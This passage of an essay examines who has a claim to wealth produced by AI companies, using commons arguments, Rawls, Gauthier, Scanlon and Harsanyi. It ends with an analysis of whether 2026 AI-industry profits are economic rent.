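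By 2025 companies were deliberately training models on AI-generated data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek improved several small models with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its larger R1 system. Reinforcement learning also turns a system's own attempts into new training data. So a latecomer can often learn from an existing AI system more cheaply than the first company learned from the web, and this part of Furendal's answer is less convincing than it once was.

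But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their systems' answers to build competing systems, even though both companies trained on other people's text, often without asking. This restriction is better evidence of enclosure than model collapse is.

Free access to human text has also narrowed. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that bots account for 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic to Wikipedia and its sister projects, and that the bandwidth used for downloading images and video has risen 50% since January 2024. In November 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged Google, OpenAI and others to stop scraping and pay for access. Wikipedia's parent foundation now has paid deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Anyone can still copy the text for free, so these deals mostly cover the cost of servers.

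People can damage a commons of knowledge without taking anything out of it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, explains this using Elinor Ostrom's Nobel-winning research on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. Copying a dataset doesn't shrink it, but hosting, checking and documenting it uses up money and labour, which are limited. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, warned early on that AI systems may degrade the commons they depend on. Vincent, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, thinks this has begun. People who used to visit Stack Overflow or Wikipedia now ask a chatbot. A chatbot is a "club good", like a private swimming pool, because many people can use it at once but the owner can exclude anyone who doesn't pay.

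These are good reasons for AI companies to pay for upkeep, and Khattar and Kostakis propose a "commons levy" on heavy commercial users. But upkeep is cheap by the industry's standards. Wikipedia's parent foundation spends around $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter of 2026.

*AI automation is enclosure* argues that AI companies are enclosing people's ability to earn a living by thinking. That would explain why a translator displaced by AI feels robbed even though every web page is still there. But nobody calls it enclosure when a human translator takes another's customers by charging less.

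The best reply to the objection is that Van Parijs's fee is owed for using something that belongs to everyone, whether or not anyone else has less of it. How much each person is owed depends on which left-libertarian is right. Steiner would give each person an equal share of the text's market value, which is close to nothing. Otsuka cares about what people can do with their share. A retired cleaner and a company with $10 billion of chips can read the same web pages, but the cleaner gets fewer opportunities from them and so could ask for more.

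### Novelists, plumbers and AI companies

Novelists and plumbers both rely on what earlier people made, such as a language or centuries of work on pipes. If using this inheritance creates a debt, everyone with an income owes one. Paine and Simon accepted this, and both wanted to tax people in general. On their view, an AI company owes what any equally rich company owes. Justifying an extra charge on AI would require some further difference between the company and the plumber.

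People who treat AI systems differently from human writers usually point to scale. Furendal says AI systems consume all of human culture that exists in digital form, while a novelist has read a few thousand books at most. That might make the debt larger, but it's hard to see why reading a thousand books should create no debt if reading all of them does.

A better way to compare novelists, inventors and AI companies is by what each gives back. A novel joins the public domain when its copyright runs out. An inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention, and usually loses the exclusive right after 20 years. The novelist and the inventor both take from the common stock and later add to it. An AI company that keeps its models' parameters secret may never add them, and Khattar and Kostakis complain that companies are using open inputs to make closed outputs. By this test, DeepSeek, which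 publishes its parameters for anyone to download, owes less than OpenAI does for the models whose parameters it keeps secret. Some older firms would also fail the test. Coca-Cola has kept its recipe secret for more than a century, though the recipe draws on far less of other people's work than a model trained on much of the world's writing.

### How much of an AI system is land

Even someone who accepts all this still has to decide what share everyone is owed. Applying Paine's share of a tenth to Anthropic's value when it went public would give $150 billion, and applying Simon's 90% would give $1.35 trillion.

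Calculating George's tax requires the price of the bare land, such as the $100,000 that the farmer's field was worth before he cleared it. The equivalent for AI is the price companies would pay to train on the common stock before anyone had done any work on it. No such price exists, because most of the stock is free to copy.

We could instead subtract the value of the improvements from the value of the whole company. Suppose a rival could rebuild everything Anthropic has made for $200 billion. The remaining $1.3 trillion of the company's value would then count as land. This method works for a house because the site is almost the only thing a builder can't reproduce. But Anthropic's remaining value also includes its head start, its customers' habits, its contracts for scarce chips and investors' hopes for systems that don't exist yet, and little of that was inherited from anyone.

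What counts as land can also change over time. George held that the common right to land extends to improvements that can no longer be told apart from it, such as old drainage. The transformer was Google's improvement in 2017, but Google published it, and AI developers now commonly build on it. A follower of George could argue that it has become land, and that today's secret methods will too if they leak.

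Vincent, who also co-wrote the paper on collective bargaining, responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 proposal for an AI dividend by suggesting that the burden of proof fall on companies. The tax would presume that more capable systems draw more heavily on the commons, and a company could reduce its bill by showing which data its systems' capabilities came from. Companies would then do the measuring, since they have the records and would have a reason to use them. But more compute or better research can also make a system more capable, and the methods for tracing capabilities to data are still poor. Somebody would also have to choose the initial rate, much as Paine chose a tenth.

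### Payment without ownership

Paine would have let farmers keep their farms. Furendal likewise concedes that his commons argument shows only that the companies owe compensation, and that a basic income or a one-off grant to every citizen might be enough. The argument does not require the public to own part of an AI company.

The difficulty of measurement is still a reason to collect payment in shares. The legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that companies producing generative AI would pay in equity, partly to compensate creators and the wider public for the use of their work and data. If a government had charged Anthropic 5% of its value in May 2026, the tax would have been about $48 billion in cash. The same 5% in shares would have been worth about $75 billion by November. Had the price fallen instead, the shares would have been worth less than $48 billion. A government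 that takes shares doesn't have to guess what the company will be worth, but it still has to choose the percentage.

Furendal thinks ownership would also be easier to defend politically, because many people see a tax on profits as taking what belongs to someone else but accept that an owner collects dividends. This is a point about persuasion, and it works only if people already believe that the public had a claim to the shares. He argues for giving the public control as well as money because of the danger that a few AI companies could grow rich enough to bend elected governments. That danger, if real, would exist even if the companies had paid for all their training data.

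### Taxpayers as investors

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that the public has a claim as an investor. Her book *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) points out that public money paid for much of the technology inside the iPhone, including the internet, GPS and the research behind the voice assistant Siri. The state took the early risks, but private firms kept most of the profits. Around 2010 the US government backed loans of $535 million to the solar-panel maker Solyndra and $465 million to Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt and taxpayers bore most of the loss. Tesla repaid its loan with interest, and its shareholders received the gain when its shares soared.

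Capita's essay correctly sets Mazzucato's argument aside as a different one. In the inheritance argument, people have a claim because nobody in particular made the common inheritance, while in Mazzucato's they have one because they paid for something, as Anthropic's shareholders did.

The public's claim as an investor therefore depends on the terms of the funding. Research grants rarely entitle the government to a share of later profits, and someone who gives a friend $1,000 can't demand part of the restaurant the friend opens years afterwards. Governments also pay for research so that everyone can use the results, as AI companies did. Mazzucato's argument is more convincing for future funding, since a government can ask for shares or royalties before it hands over the money.

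The claim is also smaller than it sounds if the public asks for an ordinary return. Suppose governments spent $5 billion on the research behind today's systems and the money earned 7% a year for 20 years. The governments would be owed about $19 billion, a little over 1% of Anthropic's value when it went public, and the rest of the industry would owe part of that. A venture investor would have asked for a share of the company instead, but would have done so before investing.

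Mazzucato has also accused companies of extracting value that others created. *Dismantling AI capitalism* (Verdegem, 2022) applies this distinction between creating and extracting value to technology companies that collect data without meaningful consent or fair payment. This complaint concerns how companies make their money, so it would stand even if the state had never funded any research.

An investor's return goes only to the investor. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, whose 2012 image-recognition system helped set off the current AI boom, relied partly on Canadian public money. Google bought the group's start-up the following year for a reported $44 million. If public funding earns a return as an investment does, Canadian taxpayers have a claim to some of the wealth that followed, but a farmer in Bihar does not.

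## The claim from fair agreement: what people would accept as the rules

Founders, novelists and taxpayers can all point to something they contributed before the profits arrived, such as a risky investment, a book or a research grant. Philosophers who start from fair agreement think these contributions give no one a claim to AI wealth until a society has rules for dividing it, so they ask which rules people would accept.

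There are two main accounts of what rules people would accept. David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, imagined a bargain between people who know what they own and want the best deal they can get. Rawls and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined people looking for rules that are fair to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces the self-interested version back to Thomas Hobbes and the fairness version to Immanuel Kant.

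The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that no real society made either agreement, and a shareholder can point out that she never signed anything. Gauthier answers that the imaginary bargain is a thought experiment for working out what people have reason to accept. So a shareholder who rejects the result has to find a fault in the reasoning.

### Splitting a joint product

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier assumed that people care about their own interests and asked why they would accept any rules at all. He answered that they can produce more together than apart, but only if they trust each other. Each would do best by cheating while the others kept their word, and if everyone reasons like that, nobody cooperates. A rational person will therefore accept limits on the pursuit of gain, as long as others do too.

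They also need a rule for dividing what they make. Suppose the owners of AI companies could make 20 units of wealth alone, the workers could make 10 alone, and together they make 100. The most the owners could ask for is 90, because the workers would walk away from anything less than 10. The most the workers could ask for is 80. Gauthier measured what each side gives up by its relative concession:

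relative concession = (most it could ask for − what it gets) ÷ (most it could ask for − what it makes alone)

If the owners get 55 and the workers get 45, each side concedes 35 out of a possible 70, which is half. Any other split makes one side concede more than half. If the owners got 70 and the workers 30, for example, the workers would concede 71% and could ask why they should when the owners were conceding only 29%. Gauthier's rule picks the 55–45 split because it makes the largest concession as small as possible.

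The Shapley value gives the same answer here. The owners add 20 if they join first and 90 if they join second, an average of 55. But Gauthier also gives a reason to accept the split, which the Shapley calculation did not. Neither side can hold out for more without demanding a bigger sacrifice from the other than it would make itself.

In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing the problem as a bargain. Instead, he compared the share of the possible gain that each side receives, and looked for the outcome that makes the smallest share as large as possible. In the example, each side still gains 35 out of a possible 70. Braybrooke (2010), in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, calls equal advantage and equal concession twins, and asks whether people should accept the inequalities that such a rule preserves. In the example, the owners end up 10 ahead of the workers only because they started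 10 ahead.

That makes the starting point very important, and Gauthier limited it with his own version of the Lockean proviso, under which nobody may bring to the bargain something they got by making another party worse off. If 8 of the owners' 20 came from tools they took from the workers, the fair starting point is 12 for the owners and 18 for the workers. Adding 35 to each gives 47 and 53. If copying books without a licence made authors worse off, the authors could ask for the same kind of correction.

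Gauthier justifies the proviso by the self-interest of the strong, not by kindness. *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion* (Cook, 2015) explains his reasoning that people who accept a bad deal out of desperation will break it when they can, so the strong would have to spend money on enforcing it.

### When the owners need nobody

Now suppose AI can do all the work. The owners alone make 100, the workers alone still make 10, and together they make 110, so there is no surplus to divide. The workers' share falls from 45 to 10, even though the total has gone up. Even that 10 depends on the workers keeping some land, tools and customers of their own.

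Under Gauthier's theory, this isn't unjust, because the two sides have nothing to gain from each other. Critics call this the problem of exclusion, since people who can't offer anything in return fall outside the rules of justice altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those at risk. Full automation could put most of the working population at risk too.

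The workers might still gain a share by threatening to riot. If riots would cost the owners 20, the owners would gain by handing over 15 to prevent them. But bargaining theorists usually rule out force, since a deal made under threat is hardly different from having no deal. Rawls criticized the result as "to each according to his threat advantage". The workers' threat would also weaken if the owners automated their guards.

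Gauthier's defenders have mostly answered the objection as it concerns disabled people, but their replies are relevant to displaced workers too. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that rehabilitation is worth paying for because everyone gains when more people can contribute. The same argument supports retraining a translator as a nurse, as long as there is some job in which she adds more than the training costs. For people who can't contribute at all, Becker proposed a social insurance scheme that benefits everyone who pays into it, since anyone might need care one day. But people who know they are healthy won't want to pay the same premium as people who are already ill. A shareholder who expects automation to make her richer has even less reason to buy insurance against it.

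Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers replied that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, and that widespread trust makes agreements cheaper to enforce. Displaced workers who obey the law and leave the data centres alone contribute in this sense, but on Gauthier's terms their contribution is worth only what the owners would otherwise spend on security.

Another philosopher, Andrew Cohen, approached the problem using the example of pets. If Bob will make a deal with Jane only if she promises not to hurt his dog, Bob's demand protects the dog. An owner might likewise insist on terms that protect an unemployed brother. People without rich friends or relatives would get nothing this way.

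For AI, the workers' best chance may be to make a deal before automation arrives, while the owners still need them. Suppose automation is ten years away. Without a long-term deal, the workers get 45 a year for ten years and then 10 a year for the next ten. They could offer to take 35 a year now in return for 20 a year later. Both sides would get the same totals over the twenty years, but the owners would get some of their money sooner and the workers' income would fall less sharply.

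This deal has two problems. The workers are paying for the later income themselves, so it is closer to a pension than to a share of AI wealth. And once the owners no longer need the workers, they have good reason to stop paying. The philosopher Jean Hampton made a similar criticism of Hobbes, arguing that whatever stops people cooperating before a contract will also tempt them to break it afterwards. Gauthier thought rational people would train themselves to keep their agreements, but he assumed they were among others like themselves. The workers would be wise to ask for something the owners can't easily take back.

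### Choosing rules without knowing your place

Rawls thought that bargaining strength should not count at all. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971), he imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society in what he calls the original position. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but a "veil of ignorance" keeps them from knowing their own class, talents, religion or plans in life. Someone who doesn't know whether she will turn out to be an Anthropic founder or a taxi driver can't tilt the rules in her own favour. The veil covers talents because Rawls thought that nobody earns the talents they are born with.

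Rawls argued that these people would first secure equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, and then fair equality of opportunity. For income and wealth they would choose the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Because they don't know the odds of ending up at the bottom and are choosing for their whole lives, they would focus mainly on the worst position they might occupy.

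Suppose a country can choose between three schemes for taxing AI companies. With low taxes, owners get 200 each and workers get 10. With medium taxes, owners get 120 and workers 40. With high taxes, companies build much less, and owners get 60 and workers 35. Under the difference principle, the country should choose medium taxes, because workers get the most under them. Owners still get three times as much as workers, but Rawls accepts this because taking more from owners would leave workers poorer. He meant the principle for the members of a single society, so it doesn't directly help workers abroad.

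Cohen (2009), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, attacks the reasoning about incentives. Rawls and the philosopher Brian Barry had argued that if an unequal scheme makes everyone better off than an equal one, it would be perverse to reject it. Cohen replies that if owners and workers can produce 160 together, they could also split it 80 and 80. The equal split is impossible only if the talented refuse to work as hard for 80, and Cohen argues that people who sincerely believed their talents gave them no right to more would not refuse.

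Rawls's defenders say that his principles apply to institutions like tax law and property, and leave people free to decide what job to take and what pay to ask for. This defense seems a little convenient for the highly paid. But Cohen's objection is stronger against an engineer who holds out for $4 million than against a pension fund, which owes its members the best return it can find and can't accept a lower one for the sake of justice.

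Scanlon drops the veil and asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject if everyone knew who they were and wanted to live with others on terms that all could accept. The displaced translator, who lost the equivalent of 7,000 yuan a month, could reasonably reject a rule that lets companies keep everything however many livelihoods their systems destroy. A rich shareholder would have a much weaker complaint against a rule that shares some of the profits, because the shareholder would lose only part of a fortune.

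Scanlon's method compares complaints one at a time and doesn't add them up. Suppose a levy would pay ten million people $5 each but ruin a few shareholders who had put their whole pensions into AI companies. Each of the ten million could complain only about missing $5, so the pensioners could reasonably reject the levy, even though it would raise $50 million. A government could meet their objection by exempting small holdings.

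Critics call Scanlon's theory circular, since we need a view of what is fair before we can tell which rejections are reasonable. But the theory does help identify a wrong that income figures leave out. Cook points out that on Scanlon's view, people with plenty of money can still suffer an injustice if others treat them as inferiors. This would be true of people who received generous payments but whom everyone regarded as useless.

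### Owning a share or receiving a transfer

Rawls thought it wasn't enough for governments to apply the difference principle by letting companies keep their profits and then taxing them to help the poor. According to National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy*, which is critical of him, he considered capitalism unjust even with a welfare state and accepted only two alternatives. One was democratic socialism, in which society owns the means of production. The other was a property-owning democracy, a market economy in which the government keeps ownership of capital widely spread. He borrowed this second idea from the economist James Meade.

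In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that governments should spread skills, computing power and ownership before AI concentrates wealth, because afterwards the owners may be powerful enough to avoid taxes. They cite the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, housing and business loans. They also note that states depend on citizens partly for taxes, so people who only receive money from the state may lose influence over it.

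Ownership and transfers can produce the same income. Suppose the companies make 150 in profit, the workers earn another 10, and the goal is for the workers to end up with 40. The government could tax the owners 30 and give it to the workers, or the workers could own 20% of the companies and collect 30 in dividends. But if profits double, the workers' shares pay 60, while the transfer stays at 30 until politicians raise it. If profits halve, the shares pay 15, and the transfer may stay higher. A newly elected government that dislikes transfers can also abolish them in its next budget.

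Shares are harder to take away than benefits, though a government can tax dividends and a company can issue new shares that shrink existing owners' portions. A worker who gets $10,000 of stock may also sell it the same afternoon to fix a broken car, and after a few years of such sales most of the shares could be back with the rich. Rawls therefore wanted continuing measures such as inheritance taxes, and a one-off handout would not satisfy him.

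National Affairs complains, perhaps rightly, that Rawls was badly informed about how the American economy works today, but the case for spreading ownership doesn't depend on his economics alone. O'Neill, in *Social Justice and Economic Systems*, thinks the debate between property-owning democracy and socialism has been too schematic. A country could easily mix the two, for example by giving some AI shares to citizens and keeping others in a public wealth fund.

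*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) considers an earlier stage, the design of AI systems. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, starts from Rawls's view that principles of justice apply to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main institutions and how they fit together. AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, welfare benefits or parole, so they deeply affect people's prospects and influence whether small inequalities grow into large ones. Gabriel concludes that the same principles apply to AI systems.

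On this view, an AI system that makes the worst-off poorer is unjust, whatever its other benefits. Gabriel's full standard also requires the system to do as much for them as any alternative design could. Private innovation followed by redistribution is not enough, partly because some chances to prevent inequality disappear once a system is in use, and partly because Rawls counted the basis for self-respect among the goods to distribute. If a translation agency replaced its staff with an AI system and a tax fully restored their income, they would still have less to be proud of than if the agency had bought a system that made them better translators.

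This test is demanding, as Gabriel acknowledges, and no engineer could compare a system with every possible design. Rawls also applied the difference principle to institutions taken together, so an invention that harms some workers could pass if taxes and new jobs more than made up for the harm. Gabriel writes mostly about how institutions use AI and says little about who should own AI companies, but his essay implies that some obligations to the worst-off can't be met with money.

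### The surfers of Malibu

Rawls assumed that the members of society contribute to it. In *A Theory of Justice*, the people who choose the principles of justice are "those who engage in social cooperation", and the principles divide what their cooperation produces. This assumption is harder to hold in an economy that needs little human labour. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, asks which assumptions behind existing theories philosophers may have to rethink because of AI, and this one seems a good candidate.

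Rawls had faced a smaller version of the problem. The economist Richard Musgrave pointed out in 1974 that someone who chooses to surf all day has a very low income, so the difference principle would seem to make people who work support him. Rawls answered in *The priority of right and ideas of the good* (1988) that those who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves". He treated leisure as a good. Someone who could work a normal day and doesn't has several extra hours of leisure, which Rawls valued as highly as everything the worst-off workers get, so the surfer is no worse off than they are.

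Van Parijs replied in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) that good jobs are partly gifts from society, so people who hold them have taken more than their share. He argued that a surfer who leaves his share to others can fairly ask for something in return.

Rawls's remark was about people who turn down work, and the translator hasn't turned any down. Counting her empty afternoons as a benefit would imply, absurdly, that losing her job left her no worse off. Rawls assumed that there was work for anyone willing to do it, and later suggested that the government should act as employer of last resort. *Rawls, Libertarianism, and the Employment Problem* (Udell, 2018) proposes adding employment to Rawls's list of basic goods, which would lead people in the original position to choose a rule of full employment.

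A rule like that is attractive while there is useful work to do. If AI could do nearly all of it, the government would have to invent jobs, and it's hard to see how pointless work would help anyone's self-respect. The objection to the surfer would also weaken. When a plumber's taxes support him, the plumber works longer so that he can surf, but nobody has to work longer for him if machines do the work. If some human jobs remain, the people who do them can reasonably ask for extra pay.

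This answers the charge of laziness but leaves a harder objection. Owners could say that justice applies between people who cooperate, and that they now cooperate only with their machines. Rawls thought that justice becomes an issue where people are roughly equal in their powers, resources are moderately scarce and everyone can gain from working together. Full automation could remove most of these conditions.

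The owners' reply wrongly assumes that they produce 100 alone. They own data centres because courts recognise their titles, police protect their buildings and millions of other people don't take the chips. Citizens without jobs still follow these rules, and the rules are what people in the original position are meant to choose. Rawls also thought that people are entitled to justice because they can understand fair terms and pursue a plan of life, and the translator keeps both capacities when her last client leaves. The difference principle can therefore survive automation if its defenders treat it as a condition that property law has to meet, rather than as a way to divide the fruits of labour. This would still leave out people who lack the capacities Rawls relied on, such as some people with severe mental disabilities, whose case he postponed.

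### Average welfare, need and having enough

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist who later won a Nobel prize, had used a version of the veil before Rawls did, in the 1950s, and reached a different answer. Imagine that you must choose between societies and have an equal chance of being each person in the one you choose. If there are n people, with welfare w₁, w₂ and so on, your expected welfare is:

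(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n

Suppose an impartial chooser has an equal chance of being anyone in the society they pick. Their expected welfare is then the society's average welfare. According to the standard theory of decisions under risk, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected welfare. So the chooser would pick the society with the highest average, even if some people in it do badly.

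The result for AI wealth depends on how much good an extra dollar does. In the table, the groups are equal in size and welfare is assumed to rise by one point each time income grows tenfold, so an extra dollar does less good as people get richer.

| Scheme | Owner's income | Worker's income | Average income | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | 200 | 10 | 105 | 1.65 |
| Medium taxes | 120 | 40 | 80 | 1.84 |
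| High taxes | 60 | 35 | 47.5 | 1.66 |

Low taxes give the highest average income, but medium taxes give the highest average welfare, so here Harsanyi and Rawls agree. High taxes give slightly higher average welfare than low taxes. If there were 99 workers for every owner, with the same incomes, medium taxes would also give the highest average income, because the chooser would almost certainly be a worker.

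Rawls and Harsanyi disagree when a small loss to the worst-off brings a huge gain to others. Suppose a fourth scheme paid owners 1,000 and workers 38. Its average welfare is 2.29, so Harsanyi would choose it, while Rawls would reject it because workers could get 2 units more under another scheme. Harsanyi thought this kind of caution was irrational. He argued that someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome would never fly to another city for a better job, since the plane might crash.

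Rawls replied that a passenger risks her own life for her own benefit, while Harsanyi's rule can require one person to lose so that another gains more. Harsanyi can answer that behind the veil the risk is your own. But his calculation assumes that the numbers describing how people gamble also measure how well their lives go, and many economists doubt this. The answer gets closer to Rawls's as we assume a more cautious chooser.

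Even so, Harsanyi's approach gives a strong reason for sharing AI wealth that doesn't depend on who made it. On the table's assumption, a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone on $10,000 a year as to someone on $1 million. If the total were fixed, an equal division among people with similar needs would be best. The main argument against equal division is that sharing may shrink the total. Gauthier would object because he thought such rules reward free-riders and treat what people own as if it were up for redistribution.

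Falling value also explains why need matters, though not in every case. Suppose we have 90 units to divide between two people, one of whom must spend 20 on medicine to be as healthy as the other. Average welfare is highest if the patient gets 55 and the other person gets 35, which leaves them with 35 each after the medicine. But suppose no medicine helps, and the illness halves the welfare the patient gets from any income. Maximizing average welfare then gives her 30 and the healthy person 60. Sen raised this serious objection to utilitarianism in 1973. People who think that need creates a claim in its own right believe the patient should get at least as much as the healthy person.

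On another view, what matters is whether everyone has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Keyun Ruan applies a related idea to an economy where AI does much of the work and wages no longer spread income reliably. Ruan argues that people should judge an economy by what it enables them to be and do, with minimum thresholds that gains elsewhere can't offset. On this view, a country could not excuse a rise in destitution by pointing to faster growth.

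The case for giving everyone enough gets stronger as AI wealth grows, because a rich society has no good excuse for leaving people without enough. But someone has to decide how much is enough. If it is 30 units, medium and high taxes both meet the standard, and the view gives no reason to prefer either. It also gives no reason to object to a trillionaire once everyone has 30, unless, as Ruan would insist, having enough includes control over one's own life and a trillionaire's power threatens it.

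Claims based on need or sufficiency also apply just as much to companies outside AI. A hungry child has as good a claim on a supermarket chain's profits as on an AI company's, and so do the worst-off under Rawls's principle. A government that wants to tax AI companies more heavily than others on these grounds has to show that it can take more from them without reducing what they produce.

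## Whether AI profits are a reward or a rent

The argument over taxing AI companies depends heavily on how much of their profit is economic rent. A government could tax away the rent and still get the systems, but taxing profit that only compensates for effort and risk leaves less wealth to share.

Rawls's difference principle can excuse a large income that people need as an incentive, but not rent, which doesn't change what they do. But that doesn't automatically entitle others to the rent. In Nozick's example, Wilt Chamberlain would probably have played for much less than $250,000, yet Nozick thought he was entitled to all of it. Proof that AI profits are rent would defeat the argument from incentives, but not the argument that their owners have legitimate title to them.

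### Who is making money

In autumn 2026, the companies that sold chips and computing power were making far more than the companies that built AI systems. The table gives their latest quarterly results in billions of dollars.

| Company | Revenue | Operating income | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (chips) | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% |
| Amazon Web Services (cloud) | 46.0 | 17.8 | 39% |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | –0.6 | –3% |
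| OpenAI (adjusted) | 10.0 | –10.9 | –109% |

NVIDIA designs chips and pays other firms to make them, so it needs few factories of its own. Its operating expenses, which include most of its research and pay, were $9.2 billion. A year earlier it had earned $36.0 billion in a quarter, which was evidently enough to keep it designing chips. Much of the increase since then looks like rent from a shortage. High prices are of some use in a shortage because they attract rivals. Amazon plans to sell its own Trainium chips for use outside its data centres by the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

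The cloud figures are harder to interpret. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that the cloud division's operating income rose 55% in a year, on sales that rose 39%. Amazon made 13.9% on its business as a whole, a company record (Amazon, 2026). But some of the cloud income is an ordinary return on the money invested in data centres. If the division had $400 billion of buildings and equipment and investors wanted 10% a year, they would need $10 billion a quarter, more than half of what the division earned. D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. The company paid out $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over the past year, and nobody will know for some time whether the spending was worth it.

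Anthropic's results show how a supplier can collect the gain from another company's popular product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters while its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion. Part of the increase in expenses was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, but the company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. When developers compete for scarce computing power, its owners can collect much of what a popular AI product earns as rent. A tax that fell only on AI developers would not reach that rent.

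The adjusted loss reported in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) understates OpenAI's full loss because it leaves out $2.6 billion in shares for staff, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

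An AI company can lose money even when there is a rent. Companies that expect a large rent will spend heavily to win it, and if enough of them compete, together they can spend its full value before any of them collects it. In that case the rent has gone to chip makers and researchers, or has paid for several companies to do the same work.

Investors' risk should also be quantified. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent hundreds of billions of investors' money. Anthropic's filing two months later doesn't support this claim for Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates from it that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion of investors' money to become worth $1.5 trillion. Its early backers could have lost everything, and they can reasonably cite all the start-ups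 that failed as evidence of that risk. The investors who put in $65 billion in May 2026 took much less risk, and their shares had risen by about half by November.

### Falling prices and rising pay

AI has become much cheaper for a given quality. Stanford University's AI Index found that a system as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Some of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which scored similarly in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated later that year that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones.

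鲍 reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years. Jassy has a reason to hope so, since Amazon sells access to many companies' models, but the forecast fits the record so far. If it is right, no developer will be able to charge much more than its rivals for long.

Falling prices don't by themselves show that rents are disappearing, because costs are falling too, and rents depend on the gap between the two. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned 67 cents for every dollar it spent on infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned about $2.08 per dollar of compute, according to Tully. Its customers were paying less for better answers, yet the company was keeping more of each sale. Earnings per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when compute became scarce.

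Top researchers take some of the gain as pay. In 2025, according to the *New York Times*, Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher about $125 million over four years, then about $250 million when he declined. Meta had to pay the extra to get him, but he would surely have worked on AI somewhere for a small fraction of that amount, so from the public's point of view nearly all of his pay is rent. An industry-wide tax on such pay might change very little about the work researchers do, but if only one country taxed it, they could move.

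### Nordhaus's 2% and the gain to users

The companies' best defence is that they keep very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much innovators generally keep by comparing productivity with profits in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Profits did not rise in step with productivity, as they would have if firms had kept the gains from better methods. Competition passed nearly all the savings on through lower prices.

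Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain from an innovation, and that these extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up. If society's gain lasts forever and people discount the future at a rate r, the share innovators keep over the whole life of an innovation is:

share kept = 7% × r ÷ (r + 20%)

With r at 9%, this comes to about 2.2%, which is Nordhaus's headline figure. By the same formula, if AI companies captured 30% of the gain at first and lost only 5% of that income a year, they would keep about 19%.

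The quick arrival of cheap rivals suggests that AI companies, like past innovators on average, will keep only a small share of the value they create. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over every kind of improvement in a whole economy, including many, such as better scheduling, that no firm could have sold. AI companies might keep more, because few companies can make the best chips or afford the largest training runs. If AI systems speed up AI research, the leader might also extend its lead. And since Nordhaus measured profits, a researcher's $250 million in pay would count as a cost.

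Investors seem to expect Anthropic either to add a very large amount to the world's wealth or to keep a larger share of what it adds than the 2.2% Nordhaus found. Anthropic had over $200 billion in cash after selling shares, so about $1.3 trillion of its value depends on the business. If that is 2.2% of what the company will add, the total is about $59 trillion. A gain that large is conceivable if AI cures diseases and does most office work, but rivals would do much of that if Anthropic didn't.

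The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Across 82 million adult users, that puts the value to users at about $97 billion for 2024, while the main providers earned about $7 billion from these services in the United States. People are not very good at pricing what they have never had to give up, and the estimate leaves out both business customers and people like the displaced translator. Still, the gap is too wide for those problems to explain easily.

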